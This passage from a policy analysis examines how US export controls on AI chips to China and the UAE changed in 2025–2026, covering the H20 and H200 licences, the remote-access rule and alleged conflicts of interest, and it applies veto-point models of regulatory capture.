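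Congress may be unable to undo the drift afterwards. A new statute normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so any of the three can block the correction if they prefer the new policy. A president who has loosened a rule can veto the bill that would restore it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

Legislators can protect a policy in advance by setting procedures that an agency must follow to change it. If the agency has to give notice, hear evidence and defend its reasoning in court, every change takes time and money, and opponents get a second chance to block it before a judge. McNollgast call this "hard wiring" a policy. An agency may leave a policy alone even when it could win in court, because winning would take too much time and money.

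The timing of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 supports the view that politicians accept limits on discretion for political reasons. In 1940 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill to restrain the agencies that ran his New Deal programmes. Six years later New Deal Democrats in Congress backed the new act. Roosevelt had died, they expected to lose the presidency, and after thirteen years of Democratic presidents the courts were friendlier to them. They wanted to make their policies hard for a Republican president to reverse. By this reasoning, a party is most likely to give up discretion over chips when it expects its opponents to hold it next. ECRA exempts chip controls from almost all of the 1946 act, so the act's limits on discretion do not protect them at present.

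However, procedures don't always favour the people legislators had in mind. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines public comments on a reform of payments to doctors under Medicare, the American health programme for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. A comment period on chip exports might similarly favour chip companies, which have more at stake in a single rule, and better lawyers, than people who worry about its effect on AI safety.

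### Buyers, sellers and chokepoints

Economists' standard model of officials who sell policy comes from Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), an article about tariffs. Each organised industry tells the policymaker how much it will contribute under each possible policy, and the policymaker picks the policy that gives the highest weighted sum of contributions and public welfare (Grossman and Helpman, *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, 2000). Organised industries bid against one another, and unorganised industries cannot take part.

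Goldberg and Maggi (1997) fitted the model to American trade protection in 1983. The pattern of protection matched the model's basic predictions, but they estimated that officials weighed public welfare between 50 and 88 times as heavily as contributions. Even at the lower figure, a contribution of $1 million would not buy a policy that cost the public more than $20,000.

That result concerns only campaign money, so it is less reassuring than it looks. A company that wants an exemption can instead offer something the official counts as a public benefit, such as revenue for the treasury or a new factory, and the official might then give each dollar fifty times as much weight as a dollar of campaign money. A payment from an American company to the American treasury leaves the country no richer, but an official announcing it is unlikely to point that out. Economists recognised investment offers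 of this kind decades ago. *Foreign Investment with Endogenous Protection*, by Grossman and Helpman, analyses what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "quid pro quo foreign investment", which companies make in anticipation of a country's trade policy and perhaps to head off new barriers.

In these models the government sells favours, but it can also create the problem that a company pays to escape, as the Stuarts did with their neglected regulations. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath describes a modern form of this in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026). A chokepoint is a place in a network, such as a supply chain or a payment system, that others must pass through. In Heath's Chokepoint State, the executive organises itself around controlling such places to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules".

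Heath cites the June 2026 executive order on advanced models, which gives "trusted partners" early access without defining who qualifies. One law firm promptly urged companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection. Heath argues that large developers may like this arrangement, because companies confident of their access can gain more by influencing an official's discretion than from a comprehensive law. If he is right, some of the companies best placed to demand a binding rule would rather not have one. He concedes that these techniques predate the Trump administration and also links them to the Biden-era chip controls. Heath expected the order to depend on companies' willing cooperation, but the administration soon showed that it could compel them when it imposed a licence requirement for Anthropic's models.

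### A worked model

A simple model combines these ideas. An official grants an exemption when

*B* > *C* + *V*<sub>1</sub> + *V*<sub>2</sub> + … + *V*<sub>n</sub>.

Here *B* is the value of the benefits offered, *C* is the political cost of granting the exemption, and each *V* is the cost of winning over one veto point. A loyalist's *V* is zero. The firm will pay no more than its expected profit,

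*P* = *π* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … + (1 − *r*)<sup>T</sup>],

where *π* is the yearly profit from the exemption, *r* is the chance each year that the government takes the exemption back, and *T* is the number of years for which the exemption would be useful. For simplicity, the formula ignores interest and assumes that the official values a dollar offered at a dollar.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the exemption is worth $100 million a year for five years. A firm that was sure of keeping it would pay up to $500 million. With a 20 per cent chance each year of losing it, the firm would pay at most about $269 million. The firm pays less because an official who can break promises to the public can also break promises to the firm.

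Suppose trading away the rule has a political cost of $150 million for the official, and the firm would pay up to $269 million. If no one else can veto the deal, any price between those amounts suits both sides. But if an independent body must also consent, and winning its consent costs another $150 million, the official needs more than $300 million. The firm won't pay that much, so the rule stands.

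If the same body must also consent before the government can *withdraw* an exemption, the firm's yearly risk might fall to 4 per cent. The firm would then pay up to $443 million, enough for the deal to go ahead again. Requiring consent to withdraw exemptions as well as to grant them can therefore make exemptions easier to sell. Requiring the extra consent only for loosening the rules is safer. The Entity List committee's voting rules work roughly this way, making a name harder to remove than to add.

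An official can also raise the price by making threats. If the official can endanger $50 million a year of existing sales, the firm with a 20 per cent yearly risk will pay up to $403 million to protect those sales and get its exemption. That is enough to cover the cost of the independent body.

By the same arithmetic, if the chance that the rule itself is reversed each year is *q*, it survives five years with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>5</sup>. Suppose a leader wants to reverse the rule in one year out of five, and an independent body that must approve the reversal would agree one time in five. The yearly chance of reversal is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

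| Whose consent a reversal needs | Yearly chance of reversal | Chance that the rule survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 20% | 0.33 |
| The leader and a body that agrees half the time | 10% | 0.59 |
| The leader and an independent body that agrees one time in five | 4% | 0.82 |
| Two officials who always agree with the leader | 20% | 0.33 |

Requiring a second body's consent makes a large difference, but only if that body decides independently. Formally separate bodies may still face the same lobbyists or fear the same leader, in which case the true figure lies between 0.33 and 0.82. The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, but reversals probably cluster around elections and trade negotiations.

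The model leaves out ideology. An official who thinks chip controls are foolish will loosen them without being offered anything, and one who thinks they are vital may refuse any offer. The model also treats each deal as a single event, so it leaves out reputation. Later buyers will offer less to an official who has sold exemptions and then revoked them, and an official who has publicly sworn never to sell suffers extra damage to their reputation by giving in. Foreign retaliation can also lead an official to drop a rule when no firm has made an offer. If another government cuts off a supply that American industry needs, keeping the rule hurts that industry, and the official may give it up to end the pressure.

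The most serious omission is that officials may reverse a rule because they have honestly learned something new, which the model counts as a failure like any other reversal. Tsebelis declined to say whether stable policy is good in general, since stability helps when the existing policy is good and hurts when circumstances have made it bad. If new evidence showed that a banned chip posed no danger, a body that blocked four reversals in five would usually keep a useless ban in force.

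## What happened to US controls on AI chips for China in 2025 and 2026?

American officials changed the rules on AI chips for China at least five times between April 2025 and November 2026, and they didn't need approval from anyone outside the executive branch. The original controls of October 2022 covered chips above set limits on processing speed and on how fast chips exchange data. The Biden administration tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The H20 calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but it has a lot of fast memory, which makes it well suited to running trained models.

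### The H20, from ban to revenue share

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chips to China, and five days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both notices to investors and expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. According to Nvidia, officials cited the security risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

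In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This is a serious argument that many people in the chip industry believe, but it was just as strong in April and doesn't address the worry about supercomputers. The most visible change between April and July was that Washington and Beijing had begun trade talks.

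In August, President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue from Nvidia's chip sales in China and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down to 15. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, agreed to pay the same share for a similar chip. When Nvidia reported its results at the end of the month, the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment.

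The arrangement earned almost nothing. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October were about $50 million, and 15 per cent of that is about $7.5 million.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced in a post that approved customers in China could buy the H200, which has roughly six times the processing power of the H20. In the post, which Roll Call (2026) quotes, he wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States" and promised conditions that would allow for "continued strong National Security". A month later, those conditions were still unclear, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department would explain them to Axios (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*,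 2026).

So the president had settled the price before officials published the safeguards. On December 19, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to a single customer, the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Officials published the rule they would use to judge that application almost four weeks later.

The administration argued that the H200 was generations behind the best American chips. It also argued that if Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could already supply Chinese companies with systems as good as Nvidia's, a ban on the H200 would cost Nvidia its sales and deprive China of little. A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with Nvidia's NVL72 and found that they performed equally well.

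The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Huawei's system links 384 chips to reach that performance, while Nvidia's links 72. It shows that Huawei can build a powerful machine, but not that it can build enough of them, and Chinese developers were complaining about the supply of chips. According to the same press report, officials also considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity, which matters more, but they did not publish their estimate.

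In January, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that China would produce AI chips equivalent to 390,000 H200s in 2026. That figure could easily be wrong because it averages two very different forecasts, one of 300,000 Huawei chips and the other of 700,000. But even the higher forecast is far below the number of chips Chinese companies wanted to buy. Nvidia and AMD would soon ask for permission to sell them 3.4 million.

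### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule that opened the H200 to case-by-case review on January 13, 2026. The rule also covers AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips. To qualify, an exporter had to certify several things:

- The chip is below two performance ceilings, one for processing and one for memory bandwidth, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
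- The sale will not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Shipments to China and Macau will stay within half of American shipments.
- The sale does not break the existing bans on military users and uses.
- The buyer will secure its site, screen its own customers, and prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
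- The American laboratory that tests each shipment has no stake in the sale and picks the sample itself.

Several of these conditions protect American customers from shortages but do not limit what a Chinese buyer might do with the chips. The laboratory test would catch an exporter who shipped a better chip under the H200's name, but it only measures performance. Only the conditions on military users and on screening address misuse, and they depend mostly on promises by the exporter and the buyer.

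CNAS considered the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", partly because Chinese law requires companies to assist the armed forces and security services, so a company such as Alibaba cannot be expected to turn them away or report them to Washington. Another reason was that chips can move between companies once they are in China. In 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used a front company to get nearly three million chips from TSMC. CNAS suggested that BIS require technology that reports a chip's location, which Nvidia had reportedly begun to develop, but the rule does not mention it.

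The supply condition has a different defect. CNAS could not see how an exporter could credibly certify that chips for China would displace nothing. TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing process and packaging lines as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Makers of the high-speed memory these chips need had sold out through 2026. Read literally, the condition might have blocked every sale, but BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips under it, so officials evidently did not read it that way.

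In the rule's preamble, BIS says it acted to keep American technological superiority and to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It cites no new finding there about what the H200 could do in China, and it does not mention Huawei. The administration may have had good evidence, but BIS did not have to present it to anyone.

### What the House committee released

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing information that the law normally keeps secret. He called it the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the totals in round numbers, and its attachments include a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026.

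By that date BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3,444,160 chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) puts Nvidia's share at 579,868 H200s, which leaves 300,000 chips for AMD. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists AMD's licences by buyer, and these also add up to 300,000.

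| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Didi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| Others (by subtraction) | 307,868 | 0 |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 |

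The number 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that officials capped how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, although the January rule contains no such cap. If there was a cap, ByteDance and Tencent each got twice that amount by buying from both suppliers. Tencent's 75,000 H200s were a sixth of what Nvidia had requested for it in December, so officials did not simply approve whatever the companies asked for.

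The committee drew attention to the buyers, who included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on the list does not by itself bar exports, and some buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, however, had been on the list since January 2025.

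The committee also said that Nvidia's applications named "possible chip-smuggling fronts". It pointed to public reports about three firms, including New Matrix Information Technologies in Beijing. Earlier in November, the New York Times had reported that the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although the firm had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises that investigation. These reports don't prove that anyone diverted chips, but a careful check on end users should catch a buyer with an empty office. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

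### How much compute the licences covered

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia lists the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. AMD lists the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion, for a TPP of about 20,900. The January rule set its TPP ceiling at 21,000, just high enough to include the MI325X.

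The approved chips could therefore perform, at their rated speed,

579,868 × 989 trillion + 300,000 × 1,307 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

Epoch AI counts the world's chips in H100 equivalents. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so the approvals come to about 976,000 H100 equivalents, or nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 20 million worldwide. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the licences would have roughly doubled their holdings. They would also have given Chinese companies about as much compute as CNAS estimated OpenAI had at that time.

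All the approved chips together, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take about three days to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size that once triggered an American reporting requirement. No single company would have had all of them, but ByteDance, with 150,000, would have needed a little over two weeks.

The conversion also raises the question of whether BIS licensed more AMD chips than the 50 per cent cap allows. In January CNAS estimated that the cap would allow 850,000 H200s, comfortably more than BIS approved. AMD had sold far fewer MI325Xs, so CNAS's figures imply a limit of only about 31,000 of them, and BIS approved 300,000. The estimate of AMD's sales may be too low, or AMD may have sold many more in the United States in the spring. The cap also applies to shipments, so a licence for 300,000 chips would break it only if AMD delivered too many.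 But CNAS had warned that the cap was a statement of current policy that officials could exceed when they chose, and the AMD licences are consistent with that warning.

### Why few chips moved

Approval permits a sale but doesn't guarantee one, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that very few chips were delivered. BIS marked the licences in its May tables "Approved, not shipped". On February 24 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Nvidia still had not delivered any, although the department had cleared around ten Chinese firms. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters quoted Kessler as saying that "very few" had shipped.

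Beijing was probably the main reason. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents in January that H200s were not permitted to enter the country. Other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", while discussing exceptions for research and universities. Because the government never published a ban, it could adjust the flow from week to week, as it had done with fertiliser exports in 2021, and keep something to offer before a summit then planned for April. Restricting the H200 also protected demand for Huawei's chips. Washington had blocked the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July, so Chinese officials would also have had reason to worry that a company that built its data centres around the H200 could lose its supply if Washington reversed itself again.

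The American side was slow as well. *The H200 Paradox* (Crosley, 2026), a February post on a data-centre contractor's blog, said that 400,000 approved H200s were stuck because the State Department objected to a sale that Commerce had cleared. Neither department has confirmed this, but it fits the licensing procedure, which lets a reviewing department delay a sale. Nvidia later said that review and licensing had taken "more than half a year" and that the approvals came with strict conditions. Some of those conditions must have been unwelcome to buyers too, since a Chinese cloud company that wanted H200s had to let an American exporter tell the US government who its remote customers were.

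In the third week of November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had licences to export them. It described the earlier shipments as limited, legal and authorised. AMD said only that it complied with export law, and gave no figure for its deliveries.

The small number of H200s reaching China is weak evidence that American controls worked, since for most of 2026 Beijing seems to have done more than Washington to keep them out. If Chinese officials had changed their minds in June, American licences would already have covered more than half a million chips. The 25 per cent duty also raised very little, because so few chips were shipped.

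### Megaspeed and the rule on data centres abroad

The loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad came from how BIS interpreted its rules. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

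Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power to customers that included Chinese firms. American officials were investigating whether it had also diverted restricted chips into China, which would be illegal. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

Megaspeed became a public issue in November 2026. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. He said the delay frustrated him.

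Adding a name to the Entity List takes only a majority vote, so four agencies should have been enough, but some of them may not have had a seat on the committee that votes, which Commerce chairs. Megaspeed's case also fell within a longer pause in listing Chinese companies. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had complained that Commerce had not added a Chinese company to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He said the president had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China.

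President Trump did not take a side in public. He said one camp "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup with China", and called both views acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Lutnick. But on November 16 BIS released the rule on remote access, and the Commerce Department disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although that was Commerce's job.

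The rule went further than a blacklisting would have. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, describes its main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
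- Data centres that operate as a linked network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites.
- Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. American companies with data centres there are exempt, though exporters must report the shipments.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

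The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s. That is too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, so the rule covers any cluster that could. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, on the ground that these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption may be hard to police, since several of the largest Chinese AI developers are retailers or social media companies, and chips used to recommend videos can also train language models.

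The rule also formally repealed most of the Biden-era diffusion rule, which officials had stopped enforcing in May 2025. According to AsiaOne, the eighteen-month gap allowed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS now makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether some of those arrangements were legal. Companies that relied on the announcement that the diffusion rule would not be enforced may therefore still be legally exposed.

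Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, thought the rule would affect China far more than putting one company on the Entity List would. She thought it came when it did because Nvidia and Huang had led the case for selling chips to China, and the previous week's revelations had put their case in doubt. Another possible explanation is that the rule was timed to President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen. It took effect on November 19, the day they were due to meet, and Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings.

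The administration did not tighten the controls further. On November 20 Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no more limits. The January policy therefore still applies, and a Chinese company can still apply to buy 75,000 H200s for use at home. A foreign data centre, however, needs a licence for new chips if it plans to use them to rent that company the equivalent of 760 H200s.

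Nvidia's board voted unanimously on November 22 to reinstate Huang, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026), and Nvidia announced the next day that he was again president, chief executive and a director.

### Who decided, and what came first

| Date | Change | Who announced or wrote it | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 exports to China need a licence | Officials, in notices to Nvidia | A rapid rise in American and Chinese tariffs |
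| July 2025 | Officials promise H20 licences | The administration, through Nvidia | Trade talks with Beijing |
| August 2025 | The government asks for 15 per cent of revenue | President Trump | A White House meeting with Huang |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The H200 moves to case-by-case review, with a 25 per cent payment | President Trump, then BIS | A reported White House assessment of Huawei |
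| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese firms | The Treasury and the National Security Council, through BIS | The Megaspeed dispute and Huang's resignation |

US controls on AI chips for China changed five times in nineteen months. Four of the changes came in the first ten months, and the fifth came after a long gap. The written rules stayed the same from January to November 2026, but in that period BIS decided how many chips to license and Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed. Much of the policy that year was made through decisions that were not published until Mast released the records.

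The president announced both payments himself, and BIS wrote the H200 rule after he had made the decision. In November, officials who had lost patience with Commerce took the initiative. Having the president's agreement that month therefore mattered more than holding a particular office. A change in whom he agrees with could also undo the November rule, which BIS issued under the same exemptions from notice and judicial review as the rule that opened the H200 to China.

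Only the H200 decision followed a reported change in the evidence about risk, and the administration did not share that evidence. In November the facts had hardly changed. Renting chips abroad had been legal for years, and officials had known about Megaspeed long before it made headlines. The new rule fits the risk better than the policy it replaced, because it covers the compute Chinese companies use as well as the chips they own. But a scandal at Nvidia prompted the rule, and it is hard to say when officials would have acted without one.

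## How were chip exports tied to investment pledges and trade truces?

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to restrict chip exports to nearly every country. Officials stopped enforcing it in May 2025, and until its repeal in November 2026 they bargained over chips with one government at a time. Those governments could offer investment, military help and trade concessions.

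### How the diffusion rule ended

The diffusion rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought advanced chips almost freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could have bought practically none. Most others, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, would have faced quotas. The quotas would have made it harder for Chinese companies to use chips in third countries, which BIS also tried to do in November 2026. The rule also put new controls on the weights of some AI models.

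Chip companies and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The Trump administration promised to replace the rule but did not fully work out what the new regime would be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". So nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked.

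BIS could have repealed the rule in May 2025 almost as quickly as it announced non-enforcement, because the Export Control Reform Act doesn't require it to propose changes first. Instead, the text stayed in place for eighteen months. During that time, exporters could not tell whether the parts that restated older BIS guidance still applied, and officials could have resumed enforcement whenever they liked, as the Stuart kings threatened to do with neglected regulations. BIS may never have thought of the rule as a threat, but a company planning a data centre abroad had to allow for renewed enforcement.

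When BIS finally repealed the rule, it dropped the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights, but continued to claim global authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It also restored the older system, in which whether chips need a licence depends mainly on which group of countries they are going to.

### What the Emirates received

The same month that officials stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework that would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The UAE was in one of the groups that had needed licences under the older system, so each shipment still needed BIS approval. Freifeld (2026) reported in the Reuters story *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that some of the licences were contentious inside the administration, partly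 because G42, the main Emirati AI company, might serve Chinese customers.

On July 10, 2026, BIS made most of those licences unnecessary. It took the UAE out of two restricted country groups, D:3 and D:4, and put it in A:5, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor*. Group A:5 consists of NATO countries and other allies. The UAE is its only member that doesn't belong to the multilateral regimes that coordinate export controls.

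The Emirati government and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, can now import AI chips without a licence. So can American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications from MGX, another Emirati company. The change also covers some military goods, satellites, and equipment for oil, gas and nuclear power.

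A former Commerce official told Reuters that the administration would no longer have room to debate these exports internally. If a shipment needs no licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy have no application to review, so they can no longer even delay it.

Saudi Arabia has also bet heavily on Nvidia for its data centres (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*), but it did not get the same status as the UAE.

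### What the Emirates gave in return

The administration's main reason was military. In its notice, BIS cited decades of cooperation against Iran and allied groups, and said the UAE had "played a key role" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also noted that the UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East. The Biden administration had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a status only one other country holds, as the Emirati ambassador pointed out (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*).

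This is a stronger case than the one for taking a share of Nvidia's revenue, because an ally that depends on American protection has a good reason not to pass American chips to China. But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner on Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. Israel carried out the strikes with the United States but is not in group A:5, which suggests that help against Iran was not enough by itself, although Israel may not have asked to join.

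The UAE also committed to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS. The Jerusalem Post describes the commitment as given in exchange for the new access but mentions no amount. BIS's notice values existing Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, which can't show whether the UAE is keeping its new promise. A matching pledge is also hard to check because an investor can count projects it would have built anyway.

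The investment also has some bearing on security, because Emirati data centres in the United States would give Washington something to seize if chips in Abu Dhabi were diverted. G42 also plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, which would bring it more firmly under American law. Its licence-free access is guaranteed for only about nine months, so the government may be keeping some leverage until G42 becomes American.

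### What has been built

The largest project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It is to include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. In December 2026, two buildings with a capacity of 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned total, were complete (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

Based on Epoch AI's estimates of power use, 200 megawatts could run about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The full campus could run 7.5 million, more than seven times what BIS had licensed for China by May 2026. These figures are rough because newer chips do more work per watt and cooling also uses power.

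A finished building may not have its chips yet, but Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips by August 2026, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*. Aleria's expansion also includes a data centre in the United States. The UAE promised this kind of investment, though the company may have planned it for its own reasons. The war with Iran does not seem to have slowed Nvidia's plans. Ruth Berry of Nvidia said in October that they "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

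The main safeguard against Chinese use of these chips, the November rule on remote access, came four months after the UAE's upgrade and also covers Emirati data centres. In the same document, BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export control system, where the UAE now ranks high.

Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued in July that the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may be right that American companies will guard their own chips carefully. But before July, BIS could use licences to set conditions on each sale, and it can no longer do so for the approved companies.

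### World Liberty Financial

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. He had lobbied for American chips for years, and he reportedly has a financial tie to President Trump's family.

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024, when he was a candidate (House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026)). An investor backed by Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly paid $500 million for 49 per cent of it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the US approved Nvidia chips for the UAE after that investment. When BIS gave G42 licence-free access in July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the sheikh had bought the stake "secretly". Representative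 Sydney Kamlager-Dove, also a Democrat, said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Trump said in an interview after the November 2026 midterm elections that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty, according to Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), an AI-generated article on a cryptocurrency news site.

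If the reports are accurate, there was a conflict of interest. A foreign official whose company needed American permission to buy chips became a large investor in the president's family business, and the president's administration later granted it. Such a conflict matters even if nobody acted on it, because other governments may conclude that they should invest too.

The sequence of events does not prove that the UAE got the chips because of the stake. The UAE had asked for them long before, and it offered military help and investment that might have persuaded even a president with no business interests. The sequence also does not prove that Trump knew about the stake when the exports were approved, or that BIS officials considered it. Proof would require evidence from inside the government about who proposed the approvals and why.

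The size of any benefit to the family is also uncertain. A price of $500 million for 49 per cent values the whole company at just over $1 billion. If the company was worth that much, the sheikh paid a fair price and the family gained mainly a willing buyer, but if it was worth much less, the amount he overpaid was close to a gift. For scale, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) cite a Reuters estimate that the Trump family made more than $800 million from selling crypto assets in the first half of 2025.

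The Oversight Democrats, who accuse the president of taking "digital kickbacks", argue that cryptocurrency has removed a practical limit on how much foreign governments can spend to please Trump. In his first term they could buy only so many hotel rooms, but a crypto business can take in almost unlimited sums with little public record of who pays. Their report is partisan, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on proving any particular bribe.

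### The affiliates rule and the truce with China

A subsidiary is legally a separate organisation, so a company on the Entity List could often get American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule of September 30, 2025, closed this route for majority-owned subsidiaries and combined the shares of all listed owners. If two listed companies owned 30 and 25 per cent of a third, the restrictions applied to the third. A front company could still evade the rule by hiding its owners.

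BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a truce with China. The truce also covered rare earths, metals that come mostly from China and that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons.

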